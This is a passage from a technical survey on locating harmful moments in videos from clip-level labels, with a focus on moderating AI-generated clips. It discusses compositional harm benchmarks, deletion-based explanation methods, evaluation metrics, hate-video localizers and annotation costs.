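| One segment | A wound | Maximum of segment scores |
| Amount | A traffic jam, which takes many cars | Sum of segment scores |
| Combination | A face and a front door | Sum of segment features, then a further network |
| Order | Powder, then a drink | A network that reads the segments in sequence |

The simplest scorer that can capture the harm is often the best. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of at most ten digits, then tested them on sets of up to 100. The network that summed features did much better on the larger sets than recurrent networks, which read the digits as a sequence. A developer who expects harm to depend only on which moments occur together, not on their order, may therefore do better without a sequence model, especially if clips vary in length.

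Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that methods which describe the whole bag do better when combinations matter, but many such methods cannot classify single items, which limits their use for localization. Models trained on labels may also learn combinations only narrowly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tests models on pairs of images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. Training on labels improved detection on similar pairs but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

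### How people and models judge distributed harm

The most direct evidence about compositional harm in video comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. They split a video $V$ into components $V_1,\dots,V_k$, which may be successive shots or the separate picture and sound tracks. If $S$ is 1 for harmful material and 0 otherwise, the video has distributed implicit harm when

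1. $S(V_i) = 0$ for every component, and
2. some combination of two or more components has $S = 1$.

As worded, a video can meet the second condition even if it is harmless as a whole, as long as some combination of its parts is harmful. If the clip of the poisoned drink had an extra shot of a packet labelled "vitamin C", the whole video would be harmless, but the stirring and drinking alone would still look like a poisoning. Wang and colleagues clearly mean videos that are harmful as a whole, and people checked the videos for harm that emerges from the composition.

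The data set has 9,725 generated videos in eight harm categories. In 6,742 of them the harm comes from successive shots taken together, and in 2,983 it comes from picture and sound together. Harm in the second group is harder to detect than to locate in time, since a picture and a sentence that are harmless separately may occur in the same second.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the harm is absent from the parts by recruiting 20 people to judge 144 videos. One group watched each video whole, while another saw only its isolated parts in shuffled order. Both groups answered whether the material contained anything harmful.

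| Harmful videos | Judged harmful when whole | Judged harmful as isolated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, successive shots | 96.25% | 2.50% |
| Generated, picture and sound | 98.13% | 4.38% |
| Real, from social media | 93.75% | 6.25% |

The rates for benign videos were between 2.5 and 6.25 percent in both conditions, so the isolated parts of a harmful video looked about as safe as an ordinary video. The study is good evidence that the harm depends on the parts being combined, but weaker evidence about whether their order matters, because nobody watched a whole video with its shots rearranged.

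#### Detection rates

Wang and colleagues then tested vision-language models, first with a general request to moderate the video and then with a taxonomy that lists and defines the unsafe categories. The table shows the percentage of videos each model judged correctly.

| Model | Parts | Harmful, no taxonomy | Harmful, with taxonomy | Benign, no taxonomy | Benign, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
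| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shots | 17.9 | 44.3 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shots | 20.7 | 38.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Shots | 11.2 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Shots | 12.1 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Picture and sound | 22.0 | 38.9 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture and sound | 15.9 | 36.4 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

A verdict of "harmful" counted only if Gemini 3 Flash, itself one of the models tested, judged the model's reasons to be correct. The models' rates would probably be somewhat higher if every "harmful" verdict on a harmful video counted, whatever the reasons. Even so, they are far below the human rates.

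Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to reason across components. That probably explains most of them, but the taxonomy results suggest a second cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate for political harm in successive shots rose from 3.9 to 54.0 percent once it had the taxonomy's definitions, which don't help it connect one shot with another. It may often have interpreted the message correctly without classifying it as a violation.

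Skipped frames do not explain the difficulty here. In a test of three models that varied the number of frames from 2 to 64, accuracy rose steeply up to about eight frames and then changed by at most 1.7 points. A wound visible for a quarter of a second is hard to detect because the sampled frames may miss it, but here the model receives every shot it needs.

The real videos came from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Of these, 128 had harm spread across shots, 50 had harm from picture and sound, and 122 were benign. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 32.8 percent of the 128 videos with harm spread across shots without the taxonomy and 35.2 percent with it, a difference of three videos. GPT-5.4 improved from 12.5 to 18.8 percent with the taxonomy. Both models judged at least 95 percent of the benign videos correctly. The weakness is therefore not limited to generated video.

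#### What training added

Training helped far more than definitions did. Wang and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, on written explanations of how the parts of each video combine. They then used reinforcement learning, with half of the reward based on the quality of the reasoning and 30 percent on the verdict. Detection improved by more than 60 points for the strongest models, with no loss of accuracy on benign videos. It also rose sharply on real videos, so the models probably had not just learned what generated videos look like.

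This result is less encouraging for a developer who has only clip-level labels. Each explanation covers why the individual components are harmless and how they become harmful together. That is much more information than one bit per clip, and the experiment doesn't show how well the bit alone would have worked.

### Tests of newer models

The commercial models in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026, and their makers have released stronger ones since. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer models on 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful online videos. In one group of questions, the model must identify a message that a viewer has to work out by connecting cues within the clip. GPT-5.5 answered 83.4 percent of these correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 82.9 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for trained annotators and 25 percent for guessing.

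The gap between 20 percent and 83 reflects a difference in the task, not an improvement in the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both benchmarks, and it scored 84.6 percent on *HarmVideoBench*, slightly above the two newer models. Every video in *HarmVideoBench* is harmful, and the correct interpretation is among the four options, so a model only has to recognize the message, which a moderator would have to notice unaided.

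Two other results from late 2026 suggest the same thing, though neither isolates harm spread over time. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports accuracies of 78.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 percent for GPT-5.5 on 354 memes, in which a picture and its text can be harmful together. For *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 real short videos, including some that promote harmful values without showing anything forbidden. Qwen3-VL separated harmful from harmless videos with 74.3 percent accuracy, while an older text model that read only the transcripts reached 78.9 percent. Adding descriptions of the sound and a second round of reasoning raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 91.1 percent. However, only 566 of the 3,190 harmful videos are in the misleading-values category, so the 91.1 percent mostly reflects more obvious harm.

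No published test of harm spread across shots seems to cover the strongest models of autumn 2026. They may do considerably better.

### What a location could be

Even a perfect detector would leave open what a localizer should mark. Suppose the clip of the poisoned drink lasts five seconds, with one shot per second:

| Time | Shot |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 second | A man stirs powder into a glass |
| 1 to 3 seconds | A cat sits on a windowsill (two shots) |
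| 3 to 4 seconds | A child drinks from the glass |
| 4 to 5 seconds | A garden |

**The smallest jointly harmful set of segments** is a set $M$ that is harmful when shown alone, in the original order, and becomes harmless if any member is missing. Here it contains the stirring and the drinking. For a clip that follows the standard assumption, every such set has one member, so this definition extends the ordinary one. It also suits a human reviewer, who sees only the two shots that explain the label. But the set is not an interval. An interval from 0 to 4 seconds includes the cat, and its temporal IoU with the two harmful seconds is only 0.5.

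An editor needs the smallest *cut*, meaning the fewest segments whose removal leaves a harmless clip. When the child drinks in only one shot, removing either that shot or the stirring is enough. If the child drinks in two separate shots, there are two smallest sets, and both include the stirring. Cutting the stirring breaks both sets, while cutting one drinking shot leaves the other set intact. The editor should also watch the result, because a careless cut could create harm that the whole clip did not have, as in the version with the vitamin packet.

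**The moment the meaning becomes clear** is the earliest time $t$ at which the clip up to $t$ is harmful, which is 3 seconds in the example. It suits a system that monitors a video while it plays, because stopping the video there prevents the harm. It is a poor explanation of the harm, because it points to a child drinking from a glass. It is worse for credit assignment, because a developer who penalized only that segment would train the generator to avoid children with drinks. The moment also depends on the order of the shots, even when the harm does not. In the clip that reveals the woman's home, it falls on whichever shot comes second.

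Marking the whole five-second clip guarantees that no harm is missed, but it includes the cat and the garden and gives an editor no help. This is right only when nearly every segment contributes to the harm, as in a montage whose relentless pace turns a series of accidents into mockery.

It seems best to record each smallest harmful set, meaning a group of segments that is harmful together but harmless if any one is removed. If adding segments never makes a harmful set harmless, the other useful answers follow from the complete list of these sets. The harmful meaning becomes clear once every segment in any one set has played, and a cut removes the harm if it takes out at least one segment from every set.

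### Scorers that read the order

Finding these locations automatically requires a scorer whose output depends on the order of the segments. For the poisoned drink, the smallest such scorer has one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the powder goes into the glass, and the scorer flags the clip if the child drinks while the bit is 1. Recurrent networks, such as those of Early and colleagues, learn what to store instead of following a hand-written rule. A transformer can do the same if it receives the position of each segment.

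A developer can train such a scorer on clip-level labels, but the data must include safe clips in which the drinking comes before the stirring. Without them, a scorer could fit the labels just as well by detecting both shots and ignoring their order. Rearranging whole shots to make these clips is better than shuffling single frames, because shuffled frames flicker, and the scorer could learn to treat flicker as a sign of safety.

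The rise in a running score from one segment to the next then estimates when the meaning becomes clear. It will not mark the stirring, which barely changed the score when it appeared. To find both members of the set, a developer has to test what happens when they are removed.

### Deletion tests

Suppose a sequence-aware scorer gives the five-second clip 0.95. It gives 0.30 to versions with the stirring but not the drinking, 0.10 to versions with the drinking but not the stirring, and 0.05 to versions with neither.

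| Segment | Score when only this segment remains | Score when only this segment is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drinking | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Either cat shot, or the garden | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, no single segment is enough to flag the clip, but removing either the stirring or the drinking lets it pass. A clip showing a wound, by contrast, would still score high if the wound were the only segment left.

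Testing one segment at a time fails when the child drinks twice, because removing either drinking shot alone leaves the score at 0.95. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) similarly found that testing items independently can work well, but that methods should vary several items at once when the items interact.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, give a procedure that does this for any scorer. Applied to segments, it works as follows:

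1. Hide the segment whose absence lowers the score least. Repeat with the remaining segments until none are left, and record the order.
2. Starting from an empty clip, restore segments in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored segments form a sufficient set.
3. Hide that set and search the rest of the clip for another one. Stop when the remaining segments no longer reach the threshold.

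In the example, the procedure hides the two cat shots and the garden first, then the drinking, then the stirring. Restoring the stirring gives 0.30, and restoring the drinking as well gives 0.95, so the procedure finds the correct set. The first step takes 15 evaluations for five segments and 210 for twenty, while testing every subset of twenty would take more than a million. The procedure can miss a smaller set elsewhere, but removing any one member of the set it finds always brings the score below the threshold.

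A second limitation, which matters for trimming, is that the sets cannot share segments. If the child drinks twice, the first set includes the stirring, so the search never finds the second set, which also needs it. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) shows the same problem in text, where a search that has found "tastes good" cannot return "tastes refreshing" because it has already used "tastes". An editor should therefore search for cuts directly, by hiding segments and checking whether the rest still scores as harmful.

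The prediction also depends on what replaces a hidden segment. Black frames may themselves raise the harm score, and cutting the segment out creates a jump. Carter and colleagues substitute average values, after finding that zeros affected predictions more. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the prediction over many replacements drawn from a reference distribution. It counts a set of features as sufficient if keeping it leaves that average close to the original prediction, and as necessary if replacing it brings the average close to the baseline. For video, the replacements could be shots from safe clips, with the other segments kept at their original times.

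The developer can also test whether the scorer responds to the order of two moments or only to the presence of both. After finding the stirring and the drinking in the poisoned drink clip, the developer swaps them and scores the clip again. If the score stays high, the scorer responds to the pair in either order. That is wrong for the poisoned drink, but right for a clip that is harmful because it shows both a person's face and their front door.

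All of these tests locate what the scorer depends on, which may not be what makes the clip harmful, and they don't work when the scorer misses the harm. The models that Wang and colleagues tested missed most such clips, so annotators may have to do some of the testing themselves. They would judge whether a clip is harmful or safe with one shot removed. Each annotator should see only one version of the clip, because someone who has already seen the child drink from the poisoned glass will not judge the stirring to be harmless.

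## How accurately localizers trained on whole-clip labels find harm

Frame-level AUC and average precision weight every frame equally, so a one-minute event counts as much as sixty one-second events. A localizer can score well on both metrics and still miss most of the events a reviewer would want to see.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 seconds of video, of which 100 are harmful: a 91-second fight and nine wounds, each shown for one second. Localizer A marks the whole fight and no wounds. Localizer B marks all nine wounds and the first 50 seconds of the fight, and scores the wounds higher. Each localizer gives all its unmarked seconds the same low score.

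| Measure | Localizer A | Localizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-level AUC | 0.955 | 0.795 |
| Frame-level average precision | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Events found, at a temporal IoU of at least 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average precision over intervals, IoU 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average precision over intervals, IoU 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A's AUC is high because 91 percent of the harmful frames outrank every harmless frame and the other 9 percent tie with the harmless frames, which gives $0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.955$. A scores higher on both frame measures, although it misses nine events out of ten. Interval scores give no credit for an event that no prediction matches. Scoring at several IoU thresholds also helps show what went wrong. B's score falls at the 0.7 threshold because its interval for the fight is too short, with an IoU of 0.55.

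Interval scores penalize small timing errors heavily when the harm is brief. If a predicted interval has the right length but starts a tenth of a second late, its IoU is 0.95 for a four-second fight but only 0.43 for the chef's quarter-second wound. Either prediction would send a reviewer to the right place. For brief harm, it seems fairer to check whether the predicted interval overlaps the harm at all, provided that the developer also counts false alarms.

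*Detection delay* is the time from the start of an event to the first flagged frame. It needs to be read together with the number of events found, because missed events have no delay, so a localizer that finds only the easy events can have a low average delay.

### Recent criticism of anomaly-detection scores

*From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao et al., 2026) measured the gap between frame-level and event-level scores for three pose-based surveillance detectors. The detectors learned from ordinary footage, without clip labels, so the results are better evidence about the measures than about weak supervision. On the NWPUC benchmark, the detectors had frame-level AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64. At a lenient IoU threshold of 0.2, they found between 54 and 62 percent of the events, but fewer than one alert in ten was correct. Scores that fluctuate around the detection threshold split a single event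 into many alerts, which AUC does not penalize.

Smoothing the scores and deleting very short detections helped only a little on NWPUC. Rashvand and colleagues also removed events lasting a few frames from one of their test sets, reasoning that a person cannot do anything meaningfully abnormal in a fraction of a second. That is reasonable for surveillance, but in generated clips the same clean-up would delete the chef's wound from both the predictions and the ground-truth labels.

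The event times used to score localizers are themselves uncertain. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected four independent sets of event times for each of three test sets. On UCF-Crime, the median standard deviation between annotators was half a second for the start of an event and almost six seconds for the end. Annotators disagreed about whether to mark the aftermath, and whether to mark the whole event or only its most striking part. VadCLIP's frame-level average precision was 0.25 with the original times and 0.49 when averaged over all four sets. Part of that rise is mechanical, since the score for random guessing also rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Because annotators' end times vary this much, a high IoU threshold partly measures how closely a localizer matches one annotator's labeling habits.

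The same researchers propose a measure that rewards early detection. If $\Delta$ is the position of a detection within the event, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the detection earns

$$s(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-7(2\Delta-1)}},$$

which is almost 1 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and almost 0 at the end. Later detections in the same event count for less. Two methods with nearly equal AUCs on UCF-Crime, MGFN at 0.863 and RTFM at 0.859, scored 0.761 and 0.480 on this measure. Because $\Delta$ is relative to the length of the event, a detection halfway through earns the same credit whether it is two seconds late in a fight or an eighth of a second late in a wound. Delay matters little to a moderator who blocks finished clips, but an editor who cuts from the first flagged frame leaves in everything before it.

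As noted above, an AUC pooled over all UCF-Crime test videos mostly compares frames from different videos, and this is the most damaging criticism of it as a measure of localization. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026) kept each method's scores fixed but recomputed AUC within each video, then averaged over videos. VadCLIP fell from 0.878 to 0.676. The best method in the audit, GS-MoE, fell only from 0.916 to 0.868, or to 0.826 with labels that combine several annotators' judgements. Most of the others scored between 0.70 and 0.80. Localizers trained on whole-video labels do find events within a surveillance video, and the best do so fairly well, but the pooled AUC is a poor guide to which localizers those are.

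AUC is also too imprecise for how researchers use it. They often claim a record for a new method on a margin of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Abdulaziz and Bondarev resampled UCF-Crime's 290 test videos 1,000 times and could not distinguish between any two methods that were built on the same features and had AUCs that close.

For each video, the researchers averaged the internal features of the eventful segments and, separately, those of the uneventful ones, then scored each held-out segment by which average it resembled more. With VadCLIP's features, this gave a within-video AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.676 for VadCLIP's own scores. The higher figure is a ceiling rather than an achievable result because the test uses the true times, and it is probably inflated because the averages still include the held-out segment's near-identical neighbours. Still, the features seem to contain more information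 about timing than a scorer trained on whole-video labels extracts.

### Hateful speech, sound and images

Among recent tests of this kind of localizer, the closest to moderation used online hate videos. *MultiHateLoc* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two collections. HateMM has 43 hours of video from BitChute, with 431 hateful and 652 non-hateful videos and marked times for the hateful parts. MultiHateClip has 2,000 videos from YouTube and Bilibili, labelled hateful, offensive or normal, also with segment labels. Training used only one yes-or-no label per video. A video is labelled hateful if at least one hateful segment lasts a second or more, so a quarter-second flash would not count.

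MultiHateLoc processes three streams:

1. An image network turns each frame into 768 numbers.
2. A sound network turns each second of audio into 128 numbers, which the system interpolates to match the frames.
3. A speech recognizer transcribes the audio with the start and end of each sentence. A language model converts every sentence into 768 numbers, and the system copies them to all the frames during which someone speaks that sentence.

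Each stream has its own transformer, which processes it over time. At every moment the model gives each stream a weight between 0 and 1, so speech can dominate in one part of a video and images in another. An attention layer then combines the weighted streams. An additional loss makes the features that the three streams produce at the same moment more similar.

Each stream and the combination then score every frame. The model takes the highest-scoring frames from each of the four lists, discounting the streams with low weights, and merges them into a set $S$. For a hateful video, the main loss is

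$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} \log \hat{y}_i ,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability that frame $i$ is hateful and $K$ sets the number of selected frames. The full loss also includes a smoothness term. Taken alone, this formula could be satisfied by calling every frame of every video hateful. The paper prints no matching term for non-hateful videos, but training presumably includes one that pushes their scores down.

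The results are frame-level average precision, which the paper calls mAP, and frame-level AUC:

| Method | HateMM: mAP | HateMM: AUC | MultiHateClip: mAP | MultiHateClip: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VadCLIP, images only | 0.531 | 0.740 | 0.348 | 0.605 |
| VadCLIP, sound only | 0.563 | 0.762 | 0.405 | 0.650 |
| Early fusion of three streams | 0.565 | 0.765 | 0.410 | 0.662 |
| Late fusion of three streams | 0.578 | 0.779 | 0.401 | 0.660 |
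| CMFusion, a video classifier run on a sliding window | 0.596 | 0.763 | 0.420 | 0.672 |
| MultiHateLoc | 0.645 | 0.799 | 0.445 | 0.750 |

Sun and colleagues describe late fusion as the strongest baseline on HateMM and report a gain of 6.7 points of mAP over it. But CMFusion has a higher mAP than late fusion in their table, and the gain over CMFusion is 4.9 points. On MultiHateClip, the gain over CMFusion is 2.5 points of mAP and 7.8 points of AUC.

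Adding the text of the speech improved MultiHateLoc's results on HateMM only when the sentences were aligned to the frames. Its mAP was 0.621 without text, 0.620 with unaligned text and 0.645 with aligned text.

The AUC of 0.799 is also pooled over all videos, so it is a weak measure of how well MultiHateLoc locates hate within a video. About 60 percent of HateMM's videos are non-hateful. If the test set has the same mix and the videos are of similar length, a model that classified every video correctly but couldn't locate hate within them would have an AUC of at least 0.80. Real classifiers make mistakes on these videos, so MultiHateLoc probably gets some of the timing right. The paper doesn't report a within-video AUC or interval scores, which would show how much.

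#### Choosing how many frames to select

The researchers varied the share of frames selected in training, on HateMM only:

| Frames selected | mAP | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.612 | 0.758 |
| Top half | 0.630 | 0.785 |
| Top third | 0.645 | 0.799 |
| Top fifth | 0.620 | 0.762 |

A third is probably the best share on HateMM because hateful speech runs over whole sentences. As with the surveillance methods, the best share depends on how much of the video the harm fills, so a third does not carry over to other kinds of harm. In the chef clip, the top third is 40 frames, and at least 34 of them show no wound. On HateMM, mAP varied by only 3.3 points across the sweep, so a poor choice of share lowered accuracy only slightly. It could lower accuracy much more on clips where the harm fills 5 percent of the frames. A developer with a mixed collection should repeat the sweep and report the results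 separately for brief and sustained harm.

#### A language model without training

*Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (Sun, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents LELA, a system that uses no training labels. LELA turns images, on-screen text, speech, music and short stretches of video into written descriptions. A language model, GPT-4o Mini, reasons about the descriptions and scores each frame. The frame's final score is the highest it receives from any type of description.

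On HateMM, LELA reached an AUC of about 0.73 and an average precision of about 0.68. (Two tables in the paper swap these figures, but the other experiments fit this reading.) Its AUC was lower than MultiHateLoc's, and its average precision was slightly higher. The comparison is shaky, though, because average precision depends on the share of hateful frames in the test. Near-random methods had an average precision above 0.5 in LELA's test, which suggests that around half the frames were hateful. At LELA's standard threshold, about 82 percent of the frames it flagged were hateful, but it found only 55 percent of the hateful frames. GPT-4o Mini is now an old, small model, and a current one might do considerably better.

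Most of LELA's performance came from speech. In a test of how much each type of description contributes, its AUC was 0.683 with speech alone and 0.723 with all types combined. Such a system would have much less information to use in generated clips without dialogue.

### Films, television and social media

The newest localizers for violence are the surveillance and film methods described earlier. Two older company studies also cover sexual content, and they used much more labelled video than academic groups usually have.

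*Multi-modal Content Localization in Videos Using Weak Supervision* (Kundu, Arora and colleagues at Facebook, 2019) describes a recurrent network trained on 70 percent of about 209,000 videos labelled as pornography, graphic content, hate speech, bullying or benign. The network took speech and images as input, and attention weights determined how much each moment contributed to the label. The researchers located the content by selecting the three five-second windows with the most attention. In a check of 271 videos, 83 percent of these windows contained evidence for the label, and 93 percent of the videos had at least one window that did.

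These numbers look far better than any others in this field, mainly because the task is easier. The study measured whether the windows gave a reviewer one good pointer to the harm, which is all a reviewer needs. It did not count the events that the windows missed, or how often a random window would have been correct, which could be often in a video that is pornographic throughout. The chef clip is only five seconds long, so a five-second window would not narrow down when the harm occurs in it.

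*Scalable Temporal Localization of Sensitive Activities in Movies and TV Episodes* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), from Amazon Prime Video, uses 41,234 films and episodes averaging 38 minutes. A team of 34 annotators watched them for sex, nudity, violence and drug use, and marked the start and end of the first occurrence of each in each video. Bloody suicide counts as violence, so self-harm has no separate score. The training data therefore combined whole-video labels with a few timestamps. About 2.5 percent of the frames showed any of the four activities.

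The model, Coarse2Fine, first estimates the probability that a frame shows any sensitive activity, then the probability of each activity given that the frame shows one. It multiplies the two and pools the products with a top-*k* mean. This split greatly reduces class imbalance in the second step, because a given activity is about 30 times more common among sensitive frames than among all frames.

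The table shows average precision over intervals, in percent, on 5,416 test videos. Scoring for each activity stopped at the end of its first occurrence because later occurrences had no marked times.

| Training | IoU 0 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3C-Net, whole-video labels only | 8.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SF-Net, whole-video labels and seven frames from each marked event | 10.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
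| First occurrences only | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| First occurrences and whole-video labels, without the split | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Full Coarse2Fine | 22.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Hao and colleagues report that Coarse2Fine doubled the average score of the best earlier method, from 5.5 to 11.4. Much of that average comes from the score at a threshold of 0, which requires no overlap with the true interval. At a threshold of 0.2, Coarse2Fine scored 5.0, and the only method that used no timestamps scored 1.1. Coarse2Fine scored higher, 15.9 at the same threshold, on 28 videos with every occurrence marked.

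The study has no fully supervised model for comparison. The closest is the version trained only on first occurrences, which did worse than the full model but had just one marked example of each activity per video. So the results don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not marking every event.

Coarse2Fine's mistakes are more informative than its scores. It flagged emergency rooms as violence, people near beds as sex, and groups around dining tables as drug use (a category that includes alcohol). Each setting often appears in the same videos as the activity it was mistaken for, so these errors are real cases of the confusion in the earlier example of the weapon and the injury. The model also missed a gun that appeared for two seconds, or about two frames at the sampling rate of one frame per second.

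According to *Learning High-Quality Pseudo-Labels for Point-Supervised Temporal Action Localization* (2026), methods that localize ordinary actions from whole-video labels still have trouble finding complete events and perform worse than fully supervised methods.

### Test data for generated video

No public test set seems to give the times of harm in generated video. Several come close, but each leaves out something essential:

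- SafeVid, from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard*, has 10,178 generated or edited clips from 21 models in ten categories of social risk, including violence and terrorism. The categories apply to whole clips, and the main task is to tell generated video from real.
- For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube. Three experts gave them 26 kinds of label for risks to young children, again per video.
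- Lin and Qi (2025), in *BrokenVideos*, provide about 3,254 generated videos in which people marked the exact pixels affected, but the marks show visual defects.
- The data set in *Explainable Forensics of Manipulated Segments in Untrimmed Long Videos* (2026) gives the times of AI-generated segments inside real videos, whether or not the segments are harmful.

A developer could get known harm times by splicing harmful footage into harmless videos. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) replaced 10 to 20 percent of each of 100 harmless videos with pornography, violence or hate speech. It used the videos to test whether language models detect and describe the risk, but they could also be used to test localization, since the positions of the insertions are known. Spliced videos are an easier test than natural ones because a localizer can find the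 harm by finding the cut.

NVIDIA's testers recorded the first and last unsafe frames in clips from Cosmos, so marking harm in generated video at scale is clearly practical.

### From filmed to generated video

Without such a test set, every accuracy figure for harm comes from filmed or uploaded video, and developers have to guess how well it transfers to generated video. The most direct evidence is discouraging. Liu and colleagues, who re-annotated UCF-Crime, took still frames from its harmful training videos and had image-to-video models continue each scene harmlessly. For example, where the original showed abuse, the generated clip shows people walking. They then tested localizers trained on UCF-Crime with the 100 resulting clips. The table shows false-alarm rates at a threshold of 0.5.

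| Method, trained on whole-video labels | Filmed test set | Harmless generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% |
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100.0% |

Memorized scenes, rather than the fact that the video is generated, could account for most of the false alarms on the generated clips. The clips reuse scenes that the localizers had seen only in harmful videos, and a localizer that had memorized such a scene would raise an alarm whether the video was filmed or generated. Liu and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be using only filmed footage. They rearranged ShanghaiTech so that each training scene was always eventful or always uneventful. One localizer had an AUC of 0.95 on new scenes, but on the training scenes with the roles reversed, its AUC was 0.16 and its false-alarm rate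 was 44 percent. The test on generated clips also included no harmful ones, so it doesn't measure how often the localizers miss harm in generated video.

Differences in resolution, colour and motion are other reasons to expect a shift. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared scores on uneventful footage only and found that every localizer they examined gave systematically different scores to videos with different resolutions and colour encodings, which are unrelated to harm. Generated clips have their own typical resolutions and colours. *MTOR* (2026) reports that neighbouring frames are more alike in AI-generated videos than in real ones, and that the similarity varies less over time. A localizer that learned to recognize a punch by its sudden motion might give a smoother, generated punch a lower score.

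A score threshold is the part of a localizer least likely to transfer from filmed to generated video. If a clip's resolution or colours raise all of its scores by the same amount, a fixed threshold gives the wrong answer, but the frames' ranking by score stays the same. In the audit by Abdulaziz and Bondarev, such shifts mostly affected eventful and uneventful frames alike, except for those caused by colour encoding. A localizer trained on filmed footage may therefore help point a reviewer to the worst moment of a generated clip already known to be harmful, but be useless for deciding whether a clip is harmful or where to cut it. This is a plausible guess, but nobody seems to have tested it on harmful generated clips.

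Testing a localizer's accuracy would not take many annotations. If it finds 60 percent of 200 marked events, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points. A developer would want 200 events of brief harm and another 200 of sustained harm, because a combined figure could hide a difference in accuracy between the two. The test set should also include harmless clips of the same kitchens, streets and faces, so that a localizer can't score well just by recognizing where harm usually happens.

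## What timestamps and segment labels add

Recording when harm occurs takes extra work, and how much depends on what the form requires. For the chef clip, the annotator might have to click on one frame showing the wound, mark a rough interval around it, find the exact first and last frames where it appears, or judge every segment in turn.

### One marked frame per event

In *point supervision*, annotators click on a single frame of each event. In *SF-Net*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2020) timed four annotators on GTEA, a set of kitchen videos. For each minute of video, the annotators needed 45 seconds to list the actions and only slightly longer, 50 seconds, to click once on every action. Marking every start and end took 300 seconds.

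Later measurements are much less favourable. In *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024) timed eight workers labelling videos from three human-action datasets, GTEA, BEOID and THUMOS14. The table gives the labelling time in seconds per minute of video.

| What the annotator records | GTEA, Ma and colleagues | GTEA, Yoshida and colleagues | BEOID | THUMOS14 |
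|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip label | 45 | 56 | 67 | 27 |
| One frame per event | 50 | 182 | 146 | 66 |
| Exact start and end | 300 | 269 | 223 | 115 |

On the same kitchen videos, one team found that clicks took 11 percent longer than clip labels, and the other found that they took more than three times as long. A third measurement supports the second team. In *OnPoint* (2026), 14 annotators took only 1.6 times as long to mark exact boundaries on THUMOS14 as to mark clicks, not six times as long.

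Kitchen videos are unusually demanding to label, since a typical GTEA video has 18 actions in about a minute. A harmful generated clip probably contains one event, and a safe clip contains none, so generated clips should require much less extra labeling work.

A click gives limited timing information. If the harm in the 20-segment chef clip is a single unbroken span, a harmful label leaves 210 possible spans, and a click on the wound still leaves 104. As *STAR* (2026) points out, a click shows that one moment belongs to the event but not whether that moment is near the start, middle or end.

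However, a click does identify which event is harmful. When a weapon and an injury always appear in the same clips, a few clicks on injuries can separate the two, which no number of clip labels can do. Because the scorer uses the same weights for every clip, those clicks also affect how it scores injuries in clips that nobody marked.

### Growing a mark into an interval

One labelled frame per event is very little to train on, so most methods extend the mark to its neighbours:

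1. Score every segment with the current model.
2. Start at the marked segment and step outwards in both directions.
3. Add each segment that scores at least a fixed share, say 90 percent, of the marked segment's score. Stop in each direction at the first segment that falls short.
4. Train on the resulting stretch as if a person had labelled it, then repeat with the new scores.

Ma and colleagues also limit how far the stretch can grow and require every added frame to have the same predicted action as the marked one. For background examples, they use the unmarked frames with the highest predicted probability of being background. A safety developer can take background examples from safe clips instead.

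In the fist fight described earlier, two segments with clear punches score 0.9 and the 14 segments of grappling and shoving score 0.4. If the annotator clicks on a punch, the cutoff is 0.81, so the stretch stops after half a second. If the annotator clicks on the grappling, the cutoff is 0.36 and the stretch covers the whole fight. Annotators should therefore probably be instructed to click on a typical moment rather than the most striking one.

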